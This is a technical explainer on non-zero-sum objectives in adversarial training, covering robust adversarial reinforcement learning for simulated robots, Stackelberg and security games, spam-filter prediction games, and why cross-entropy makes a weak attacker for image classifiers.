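# Non-zero-sum adversarial training in reinforcement learning

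## Adversarial training and the ways its objectives can differ

Adversarial training is a way to make a learning system more reliable by training it against a second system that tries to make it fail. The first system, called the defender, might be an image classifier, a robot's controller or a language model. The second, called the attacker, alters the images, pushes the robot or writes hostile prompts. Both improve during training, so the attacker keeps exposing failures that a fixed list of test cases would have missed.

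Adversarial training is usually set up as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The rationale is that a defender that withstands an opponent with exactly opposite aims should also withstand anything milder. But an attacker rewarded only for the defender's failure may learn to make the task impossible, and a robot learns little about walking if it is knocked over on every attempt. Researchers have therefore tried non-zero-sum, or general-sum, objectives, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

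### Policies, rewards and Markov games

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step, the system observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action might be the torques applied to them, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole walk, usually with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

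That picture has one learner in a world with fixed rules. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed the Markov game as a broader framework for reinforcement learning. In a Markov game, several learners act in the same world, the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, and each learner has its own reward function. For example, if an attacker pushes the robot's feet, the robot's torques and the attacker's pushes together determine whether the robot is still upright a moment later.

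In the zero-sum case a single reward function r is enough, because the attacker's reward is −r. Write μ for the defender's policy, ν for the attacker's, and a and b for their actions. The expected return is

$$J(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

and the defender's problem is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu).$$

In zero-sum adversarial training, the defender maximises a return J and the attacker minimises it. The defender's solution is a minimax strategy, meaning a policy with the highest possible worst-case return. Littman studied only the zero-sum case, and noted that this restriction simplifies the mathematics but makes it impossible to consider phenomena such as cooperation.

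His experiment gives some idea of what worst-case training achieves. He trained four players of a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid, two with a minimax method and two with ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that ignores the opponent's choices. Then he froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The ordinary learners won none of their games against their challengers, while the minimax players won 35% and 37.5%. (A perfect minimax player would have broken even, so training had not finished.) All four players won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random, but caution made the minimax players slower. They completed 6,500 and 7,200 games in the allotted steps, while an ordinary learner trained against that opponent completed 11,300.

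### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The best-known use of the zero-sum game in robotics is *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). Simulators model friction and mass inaccurately, so a policy trained in simulation often fails elsewhere. Listing everything that might differ is hopeless, but an error in the simulator acts much like an extra force. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained an attacker to supply the forces. They used five simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker with six powered joints, whose attacker could push both feet.

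Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Start both policies at random.
2. Hold the attacker fixed, run a batch of walks with its pushes, and update the defender to raise its return. Do this for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the defender fixed, run new walks, and update the attacker to lower that same return.
4. Go back to step 2 and continue until the policies settle.

The attacker has to keep learning because the defender could otherwise overfit to one particular pattern of pushes.

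Pinto and colleagues compared the results with the same learning algorithm run without an attacker. In tests without pushes, the best walker trained with an attacker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained without, and the best running "half-cheetah" scored 5,444 against 5,093. On the other three bodies, the best policies trained with an attacker scored the same or very slightly worse. Stronger evidence for the method comes from the average return across 50 training runs per task, which was higher on all four of the harder bodies, and from tests in which the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction of the ground, where the policies coped better.

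The loop searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. At such a point, no other gait would get the robot further against the adversary's pushes, and no other pushes would do more harm to that gait. In the textbook zero-sum game, the max-min and min-max values of J are equal, so it makes no difference who moves first. But Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, point out that the two values generally differ when the players are neural networks. The alternating loop also has no guarantee of converging, and Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, cite work in which it was unstable even on basic linear control problems.

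Engineers fix a robot's policy before it faces worst-case conditions in the world. This order resembles a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has made its best choice given how the follower will respond. Huang and colleagues make the defender the leader. Under smoothness conditions, and provided the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game. A Stackelberg game can be zero-sum or general-sum, because the order of play does not determine the payoffs.

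### What the attacker may do and what it earns

One obvious setting to adjust in RARL is the maximum force the attacker can apply. At zero force, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and with enough force the attacker can always stop the robot from walking. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tuned such a limit until their defender, a controller for a swinging pendulum, trained extensively under attack but could still reach its normal performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) instead limits the attacker to a fixed share δ of the robot's command, so the joints receive (1 − δ)a + δb, where a is the robot's action and b is the attacker's.

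All of these games are still zero-sum. A chess player who starts without a queen has fewer moves, but a win for one side is a loss for the other. The bounded-rationality variants of the method, such as the one by Reddi and colleagues, are also zero-sum.

Capping the attacker's disturbances does not change which of them earn it the most reward, and the strongest one allowed usually earns the most. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, saw this with a simulated car whose attacker disturbed the steering and acceleration. Some of their defenders became too cautious to drive well, some failed early in training and never recovered, and others overfitted because an attacker that always applies the maximum disturbance is predictable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial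 Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found something similar when they plotted the states a simulated walker passed through during RARL training. In many of these states the walker had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed, which meant it was spending much of its training falling over.

Changing the attacker's payoff is a different kind of intervention and may make the game non-zero-sum, although some games whose payoffs do not sum to zero are still equivalent to a zero-sum game.

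### Separate rewards for the two sides

The most direct change is to add a term to the attacker's reward that has no mirror image in the defender's:

$$r_A=-r_D+c$$

In both the zero-sum and non-zero-sum versions of Ma and colleagues' game, the attacker could disturb the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. The non-zero-sum version added a bonus, c, which gave the attacker 3 points per step for each of the two disturbances it kept below this cap. Setting c to 0 gives the zero-sum game.

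For the walking robot, the equivalent is to give the attacker a bonus at every step where it pushes at less than full strength. Early in training the robot falls anyway, so the attacker does as much damage with a gentle push as with a hard one and also earns the bonus. Once the robot can absorb gentle pushes, the attacker has to give up the bonus to bring it down. The difficulty therefore rises with the robot's skill, without a hand-written schedule.

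Ma and colleagues trained a baseline policy without an attacker and four policies with one, covering each combination of the two reward schemes and two training methods: the RARL loop, and fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the other's average past behaviour. Only the policy trained with both fictitious self-play and the bonus did well overall. It had no collisions under heavy-tailed random disturbances, where the baseline was nearly as safe, and none against a new attacker trained to beat it. When the researchers altered the car's dynamics, it was safer than the baseline but drove slightly less well. Most of the other adversarial policies were worse than the baseline on both safety and efficiency.

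Wu and colleagues change the attacker's reward in another way:

$$r_A=-(r_D+R(s))$$

Here R(s) grows as the robot gets close to falling, for instance when its torso drops below a set height, so the attacker loses reward in those states. Wu and colleagues describe the effect as weaker attacks in risky states. But the penalty depends on the state and not on the push, so the attacker has reason to learn to keep the robot out of risky states or to let it recover from them.

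They then froze each finished defender and trained a new attacker against it. On a running task, their walker scored 299.9, against 257.7 for RARL. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations of around 50, so the gap is not large. Their method also changes how both players estimate the value of their actions. In ablation tests, using either this change or the new reward alone did better than using neither but worse than using both, which suggests that the new reward accounts for part of the gain.

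### A weighted sum of several objectives

One side can also have more than one goal. The simplest way to combine goals is to weight them and add:

$$U=w_1J_1+w_2J_2,\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

The attacker of Huang and colleagues has an objective of this form. Let V*(ν) be the highest return that any walker could achieve under the pushes ν. The attacker maximises

$$U_A=\alpha\,(-J(\mu,\nu))+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\nu).$$

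The attacker is zero-sum when α = 1 and makes walking as easy as it can when α = 0. At α = 0.5 it maximises the defender's regret, the gap between the best possible return, V*, and the return the defender got. A push that no robot could withstand is then a poor choice, because it lowers V* too. Nobody knows V* exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a second robot under the same pushes.

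When the robot's reward is a weighted sum of several terms, the game is still zero-sum if the attacker's reward is the negative of the whole sum. For example, if the robot is rewarded for a weighted mix of speed and energy saved, the game is no longer zero-sum when the attacker opposes only the speed or weights the two terms differently.

With several objectives, there may also be no single best policy, only a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Choosing weights for the objectives selects a point on this frontier, but the outcomes don't change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the weight on speed does not double the speed. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that weights are not a very good way to choose a point. They call the usual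 practice of setting weights, looking at the behaviour and trying again a "semi-blind manual process".

Some points on the frontier also can't be reached with any choice of weights. Suppose the robot has three gaits: a sprint that scores 10 for speed and 0 for steadiness, a shuffle that scores 0 and 10, and a trot that scores 4 and 4. No gait beats the trot on both counts, so the trot is on the frontier. But with weights that add up to one, the trot always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. Hayes and colleagues note that random mixtures avoid this problem. A robot that sprints on 60% of its walks and shuffles on the rest averages 6 for speed and 4 for steadiness, so it is faster than the trot and equally steady on average. However, users may not want a robot that is steady only on average.

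### A limit on one objective

The remaining option is to maximise one quantity while another stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\mu J(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\mu)\le d$$

J_C is the expected cost, which for the walking robot could be the share of walks that end in a fall while the attacker is pushing. The designer might ask for as much speed as possible with falls on no more than 10% of walks. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) argue that a limit of this kind is often easier to set than a weight, since people have a sense of what speed or energy use is acceptable. They set a minimum return instead of a maximum cost, and minimised control effort. Solving the problem repeatedly with different limits traces out the Pareto frontier.

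The standard way to train under a limit uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the violation:

$$\max_\mu\min_{\lambda\ge0}\; J(\mu)-\lambda\,(J_C(\mu)-d)$$

The policy trains on its ordinary reward minus λ times the cost, which means that existing algorithms work without modification, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. Meanwhile λ follows a simple rule, given in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025):

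$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)$$

where η is a step size and λ never drops below zero. If the robot falls on 30% of its walks, the limit is 10% and η is 0.5, λ goes up by 0.1. If falls come down to 5%, λ goes down by 0.025 and speed counts for a little more again.

Bohez and colleagues had to rescale the objective to keep it bounded, because an untrained robot breaks the limit from the start and λ can then grow large enough to destabilise learning. A limit on an average also allows temporary violations. For example, a robot can lurch along and still meet a minimum average speed. They therefore used a separate multiplier for each state.

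Weights and limits are close relatives. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding a robustness term with a fixed weight amounts to using a Lagrange multiplier that never moves. They let it move. Their defender maximises its normal return subject to a floor on its return under the worst attack:

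$$\max_\mu J(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\nu J(\mu,\nu)\ge d$$

Their attacks falsify the robot's sensor readings rather than push it, but the same formula applies to pushes. In RARL, the return under attack is the whole objective. Their method only requires that return to reach a minimum, and once it does, the rest of training can improve how well the robot walks when it isn't under attack.

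Limiting the attacker can make the game non-zero-sum, depending on how the limit is enforced. A cap on each push only removes actions, so the game stays zero-sum. But if a Lagrange multiplier enforces a budget for the total force over a whole walk, the attacker's training reward becomes −r minus a penalty for force, and the two rewards no longer sum to zero at each step. Adding the two rewards together is a reliable way to check whether a game is zero-sum.

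This work doesn't establish when a different objective produces a better defender. A fair test would change only the objective, keeping the attacker's powers, the learning algorithm and the amount of training the same, and then evaluate the trained defenders against attackers they hadn't trained against. Ma and colleagues came close, using the same 20% cap in both games, but whether changing the objective helped depended on the training method.

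## When different objectives change the outcome of a game

A game can have the same equilibrium strategies as a zero-sum game even if the two players' rewards don't add up to zero. An example that can be solved by hand shows when this happens. A defender has one guard to place at one of two sites, worth 4 and 1, and an attacker picks one site to attack. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. If the guard is at the attacked site, neither side gains or loses anything. Otherwise, the defender loses the site's value and the attacker gains it.

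Suppose the defender guards site 1 with probability p. It then loses 4(1 − p) on average if the attacker picks site 1, and p if the attacker picks site 2, which is open whenever the guard is at site 1. Both losses equal 0.8 when p = 0.8. At any other p, one of the attacks does more damage than that, so p = 0.8 is the defender's minimax strategy. The attacker's best plan is to attack site 1 only 20% of the time, since the defender then loses 0.8 on average wherever it puts the guard.

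### What zero-sum games guarantee

Both calculations give 0.8 because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Under the theorem, the smallest loss the defender can guarantee itself equals the largest loss the attacker can force on it in any zero-sum game with finitely many actions, provided that both sides can randomise. This shared number is called the value of the game. Because the two losses are equal, the order of play makes no difference.

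Equilibria of a zero-sum game are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and all of these equilibria have the same payoffs. A defender therefore needs to find only one equilibrium strategy.

Finding one is easy, too. Mehta (2014), in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, recalls that solving a zero-sum game written out as a table of payoffs is equivalent to linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For the two sites, the programme is to choose p and v so that v is as large as possible while

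$$-4(1-p)\ge v,\qquad -p\ge v.$$

Standard algorithms solve such programmes in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

### What general-sum games lose

None of this holds for general-sum games as a class. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small game in which the order of play matters. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first:

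| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player expects Top and picks Left, so the row player gets 1. If the row player instead publicly commits to tossing a coin between Top and Bottom, Left and Right are equally good for the column player. If the column player then breaks the tie in the row player's favour by picking Right, the row player averages 2.5. The game therefore has no single value, because the row player's payoff depends on whether it can commit.

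Interchangeability fails in an even simpler case. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium. If one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash.

Equilibria also become hard to find. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists because a path with one known end must have another, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-complete means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for the whole class.

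In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding one is still PPAD-complete even when ε shrinks only as fast as one over a polynomial in the number of actions. The proof constructs games in which every equilibrium simulates a logic circuit gate by gate, so finding an equilibrium solves the problem the circuit encodes.

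Finding an equilibrium may be easier when a game is close to zero-sum. One measure of how far a game is from zero-sum is the rank of A + B (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it), where A and B are the two players' payoff tables. Zero-sum games have rank 0. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for ranks 0 and 1, but Mehta proved that the problem is PPAD-hard from rank 3 upwards. Rank 2 was still open at the time. The hardness applies to exact solutions, since efficient algorithms can approximate an equilibrium for any fixed rank.

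These theorems are worst-case results about games small enough to write out as tables. Games between neural networks often lack the zero-sum guarantees, so the theorems are a weaker reason to stay with zero-sum objectives in deep reinforcement learning than they may seem. They matter more for guarantees that hold only at an equilibrium, such as those researchers have proved for some language-model training games.

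### A cost that only the attacker pays

Now suppose attacking site 1 lowers the attacker's payoff by 2, perhaps because the site is harder to reach. The defender's losses don't change, so the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

Write a for the defender's action and b for the attacker's. The defender receives U(a, b) and the attacker receives −U(a, b) − c(b), where c(b) is the attacker's private cost. Add c(b) to the defender's payoff, which gives

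$$\text{defender: } U(a,b)+c(b),\qquad \text{attacker: } -U(a,b)-c(b).$$

This game is zero-sum. For any given attack, the addition raises the defender's payoff by the same amount whatever the defender does, so its best action stays the same. The addition doesn't change the attacker's payoffs. The games with and without the addition therefore have the same best responses and Nash equilibria, which linear programming can find.

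With the cost, an attack on site 1 earns the attacker 4(1 − p) − 2 and an attack on site 2 earns it p. These are equal at p = 0.4. The defender guards the valuable site half as often as before because the cost also helps deter attacks there.

The defender still expects to lose 0.8. In equilibrium, the attacker has to mix its attacks so that the defender has no reason to move the guard, and that mix depends on the defender's payoffs, which haven't changed. The attacker still chooses site 1 with probability 0.2, so the defender's expected loss is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 with the guard at site 2 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 with the guard at site 1. The attacker's expected gain, however, falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

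So a game with a private cost has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game. But that zero-sum game differs from the one a designer gets by ignoring the cost, in which the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.8.

Korzhyk and colleagues take a more general condition from work by Moulin and Vial in 1978, which allows private penalties on both sides and payoffs in different units. A game is "strategically zero-sum" if each player's payoffs can be multiplied by a positive constant so that their sum splits into one part that depends only on the defender's action and another that depends only on the attacker's. Huang and colleagues reward their attacker partly for the best return any robot could achieve under its pushes. That best return depends on the attacker's policy and not on the defender's, so the game meets this condition whenever the attacker's reward also puts some weight on the defender's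 failure. If both sides chose their policies simultaneously, the game would then have the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum one.

Most costs in reinforcement learning don't meet the condition. If the attacker pays c(s, b) at each step, its expected total cost is

$$C(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,b_t)\Big].$$

The attacker's cost C depends on the defender's policy μ as well as the attacker's policy ν, because both policies influence which states come up. Adding C to the defender's reward would make the two rewards sum to zero, but it would also change the defender's task. Suppose that C is higher for hard pushes and that the attacker has learned to push hard only when the robot leans. A robot that receives C as a bonus can then earn more reward by leaning, because leaning draws hard pushes.

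The same problem arises even if c depends only on the push, as with the bonus that Ma and colleagues gave for gentle disturbances of a simulated car. An attacker that reacts to the state will choose different disturbances when the car drives differently. The term c would be private if the attacker fixed all its pushes in advance and the walk had a fixed length. The penalty that Wu and colleagues gave their attacker depends directly on the robot's posture, so it wouldn't be private even then.

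### Committing first and misjudging the attacker

If the defender in the two-site game publicly commits to guarding site 1 with probability 0.4, the attacker earns 0.4 from either site. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, it attacks site 2 and the defender loses 0.4, half its loss in the Nash equilibrium. This result barely depends on the tie-breaking assumption, because the defender can guard site 1 with probability 0.41 instead. The attacker then strictly prefers site 2, and the defender loses 0.41.

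The defender gains because it cannot change its strategy after committing. If the attacker always went to site 2, an uncommitted defender would want to move the guard there. The attacker would expect this and return to site 1. A binding commitment prevents the defender from moving the guard. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the leader is still guaranteed to do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium when the follower has several best responses, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

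However, the leader has to know what the follower wants. If the attacker in fact has no cost, it attacks site 1 and the defender loses 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, three times what the minimax strategy would have lost. The table gives the defender's expected loss for three commitments:

| Probability of guarding site 1 | Attacker pays 2 to attack site 1 | Attacker pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
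| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, with the tie in the defender's favour | 2.4 |

A small error in the defender's cost estimate can make it lose 2.4. If the true cost is 1.9 instead of 2, the attacker earns 0.5 at site 1 and 0.4 at site 2, so it attacks site 1. If the defender guards site 1 half the time, it loses slightly more when the estimate is right, but the attacker stays at site 2 for any cost above 1.5. If the cost can only be 2 or 0, guarding site 1 with probability 0.4 beats the minimax strategy on average only when the chance of no cost is below 20%.

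Stackelberg training algorithms for robots are designed to gain the same first-mover advantage, and they run a similar risk if real disturbances don't follow the objective the designer gave the attacker.

### Security games

The two-site example is a security game, a type of model that engineers have used to schedule police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and air marshals on US flights. The defender has enough resources to cover only some targets, and the attacker chooses which target to attack. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender has covered it. The payoffs need not be opposites. For example, an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the expense of the attack, which may matter little to the defender.

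Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Nash strategies in such a game are exactly its minimax strategies in a zero-sum game that keeps the attacker's payoffs and gives the defender their negatives. The result requires that the attacker attacks exactly one target, and that covering a target always makes an attack on it strictly better for the defender and strictly worse for the attacker. It holds under any restrictions on which targets the defender can cover together.

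The proof works by rescaling the attacker's probabilities. Let ΔU_D(i) be the amount by which covering target i helps the defender when an attack comes there, and ΔU_A(i) the amount by which it hurts the attacker. If the attacker chooses target i with probability q_i, then moving from coverage probabilities x′ to x changes the defender's payoff by

$$\sum_i q_i\,(x_i-x'_i)\,\Delta U_D(i).$$

In the related zero-sum game, ΔU_A(i) replaces ΔU_D(i). Changing every q_i to the same multiple of q_i ΔU_D(i)/ΔU_A(i) cancels the difference, so the defender ranks its strategies as before. The attacker still uses the same targets, which are all equally good for it. Each equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other, with the same defender strategy but different attack probabilities.

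The theorem covers more than private costs. In one of the paper's examples, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching it, depending on the target. The theorem applies even though the game isn't strategically zero-sum, and the defender covers each target with probability 1/3. To maximize its worst-case payoff, the defender would instead cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The defender's equilibrium coverage depends on the attacker's payoffs, so a mistake about those payoffs leads to the wrong coverage.

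As in zero-sum games, the equilibria of security games are interchangeable, and the attacker gets the same payoff in all of them. Unlike in zero-sum games, the defender's payoff can differ between equilibria. In another example from the paper, the defender always covers the same target, but its expected payoff is 1 in one equilibrium and 2/3 in another, depending on how the attacker chooses between two targets it values equally.

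A defender may also not know whether the attacker has watched its patrols, and so whether to plan for a Stackelberg game or a simultaneous one. Often this doesn't matter, because every optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy if a resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Airport checkpoints satisfy this condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours.

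The difference can be large when the condition fails. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with four targets in which one resource covers either the first two or the last two. The attacker wants only the first two, and the defender much prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2. If the defender commits to splitting its time equally between the pairs, the attacker attacks target 1 and the defender's payoff is 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender always covers the first pair, the attacker attacks target 2 and the defender's payoff is −2.

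To measure how common such cases are, the researchers generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack, the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when resources had to cover targets in fixed groups. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed in many more. When there are several attacks, a sensitive target may be certain to be attacked in the Nash equilibrium, and if a guard there would barely reduce the damage, the guard does more good elsewhere. A defender that commits first can still protect the target, because doing so sends the attacker to other targets.

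### Spam filters

Spam filtering provides a test on real data. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) models it as a game in which the filter and email senders have conflicting but not exactly opposite goals. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the filter commit first and compares several objectives for the sender.

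The filter gives each email a score z, a weighted sum of the words in it, and blocks the email if z is positive. A single "sender" stands for everyone who writes email, honest or not. It sees the filter and alters the training emails. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, let w be the filter's weights, and let x and x′ be an email before and after the alteration. In the version with a logistic loss, the two sides minimise

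$$\text{filter: } \frac1n\sum_i\log(1+e^{-y_iz_i})+\frac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{sender: } \frac1n\sum_i\log(1+e^{z_i})+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i\|x'_i-x_i\|^2$$

The last term in each line is a private cost, which penalizes the filter for large weights and the sender for changing its emails. If the rest of the sender's objective were the negative of the filter's loss, the private-cost argument would apply and the game would be equivalent to a zero-sum one.

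But here the sender's loss doesn't depend on y, because every sender wants its email delivered. This conflicts with the filter's goal for spam, but the two losses are identical for legitimate mail. A worst-case sender would try to get legitimate mail blocked, since that hurts the filter. It would also keep disguising spam that already gets through, because the filter's loss on missed spam grows without limit, whereas the logistic sender gains almost nothing from further changes once an email's score is very low.

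Brückner and Scheffer tested three senders with the same filter loss and the same kind of charge for alterations: the worst-case one, the logistic one, and one with a linear loss, which simply wants z to be low. They used four collections of email, the largest with 169,612 messages from an email provider. Each filter trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection. The researchers then tested it on the later emails, divided into 20 consecutive periods, and counted the periods in which one method's accuracy was significantly better than another's. (Their measure combined the share of blocked emails that were spam with the share of spam that the filter blocked.)

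The filter trained against the logistic sender beat the one trained against the worst-case sender in 48 periods and lost in 9. The filter trained against the linear sender beat the worst-case one in 46 periods and lost in 17. The linear sender has no point at which it stops disguising spam, so its result suggests that much of the benefit came from dropping the assumption that senders want legitimate mail blocked.

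This is close to a fair test of the objective, since the sender's loss is the main thing that changes. But the worst-case game needed a different solution method, and the counts don't measure how large the differences were. An older worst-case method, which limits the sender to rescaling features of the emails, lost to the logistic version by only 30 to 18. It also beat the new worst-case version by 39 to 10, so worst-case reasoning doesn't fully explain the new version's poor results.

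Having the filter commit first made little difference. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat a filter from the simultaneous game in 16 periods and lost in 14. But the Stackelberg model rests on weaker assumptions. It requires the sender to respond to the filter by minimising its own cost. Playing the Nash strategy is safe only if the sender also plays its equilibrium strategy, the sender doesn't know the filter in advance, and the game has only one equilibrium. With two equilibria, the filter and the sender could follow different ones and both do arbitrarily badly.

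The proof of uniqueness in the 2009 paper contained an error. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced it with a proof under stricter conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature, and with equally weighted emails and logistic losses, it is sufficient for the product ρ_F ρ_S to be at least 1. To meet this condition, the less the sender is penalized for changing its emails, the more the filter must be penalized for large weights. In experiments, every run reached the same equilibrium even when the product was as low as a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or a sixteenth of that value, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

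At equilibrium, the sender behaved plausibly even though no rule specified which emails to leave alone. On the provider's emails, the logistic version added about 23 words to each spam message and deleted 31, but changed fewer than two words in each legitimate message.

The Nash filters did well on later emails. The logistic one beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 periods and lost in 5, and it beat a worst-case filter in 57 and lost in 5. The comparison with the worst-case filter is a weaker test than the one in the Stackelberg study, because this worst-case filter assumed a sender with different powers, who could only delete up to 25 words from each spam email. An ordinary classifier that ignored the sender beat the worst-case filter in 30 periods and lost in 20. The Nash filters' advantage over ordinary classifiers shrank with more training data, and one of the two algorithms for finding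 the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

Brückner and colleagues also tested senders that don't behave as assumed in the model. On the provider's emails, the logistic Nash filter scored 0.925 against a sender that played the equilibrium, while ordinary logistic regression scored 0.912. When the sender changed nothing, the Nash filter scored 0.924 and logistic regression scored 0.957. Preparing for an active sender therefore lowered the score against a passive sender by more than it raised the score against an active one. On the mailing-list emails, the gain was larger than the loss.

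The researchers also could not measure how willing real senders were to change their emails. They tried to estimate ρ_S by training the filter on the oldest messages and checking it on slightly newer ones, but its accuracy there hardly varied with ρ_S. The choice of ρ_S mattered more on the much later test emails.

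## Image classifiers: why the attacker and defender need different losses

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that the attacker and defender of an image classifier should train on different losses, even though their goals are usually exactly opposite, since the attacker tries to cause the mistakes that the defender tries to avoid. In spam filtering, by contrast, the two sides have different losses because their goals are not exactly opposite. Image classification is supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but robotics researchers have also cited the argument in reinforcement learning.

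### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attacker

A classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j, such as "cat" or "truck", and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a small change η to the image x. In the most common test, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 8, which people barely notice. If y is the right class, θ the classifier's weights and ε the limit on the change, the defender's problem is

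$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_j f_j(x+\eta)\ne y\}\Big].$$

The term in the brackets is 1 if the classifier makes a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. This game is zero-sum.

Neither side can train on the error itself. Both improve by following gradients, and a tiny change to the image or the weights almost never changes which class comes out on top, so the gradient of the error is zero nearly everywhere. In practice both sides use cross-entropy instead:

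$$\ell=-\log p_y,\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

where p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to class j. The attacker raises this loss by projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that each end with a return to the permitted range. The defender then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A survey, *Adversarial Training* (2024), notes that attackers often use cross-entropy.

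The defender can soundly use cross-entropy in place of the error because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. When the classifier makes a mistake, some other class has at least as much probability as the right one. The right class's probability, p_y, is then at most one half, so the loss is at least 1 if the logarithm is in base 2. An average loss of 0.1 therefore means that the classifier gets at most 10% of the images wrong.

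For the attacker, the same property is useless. Raising an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily raise the error. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker can choose between two changes to an image:

| Change | Right class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | almost 0 | 0.80 |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A, and the classifier still gets the image right. B would have fooled it.

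The reason becomes clear when the loss is written in terms of the gaps M_j = f_j − f_y between each wrong class and the right one:

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{M_j}\Big).$$

Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes, but a mistake requires only one of them to score higher than the right class. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore isn't always the best way for an attacker to cause a mistake. With two classes, the two goals coincide, because both require raising the only wrong class's score relative to the right class's.

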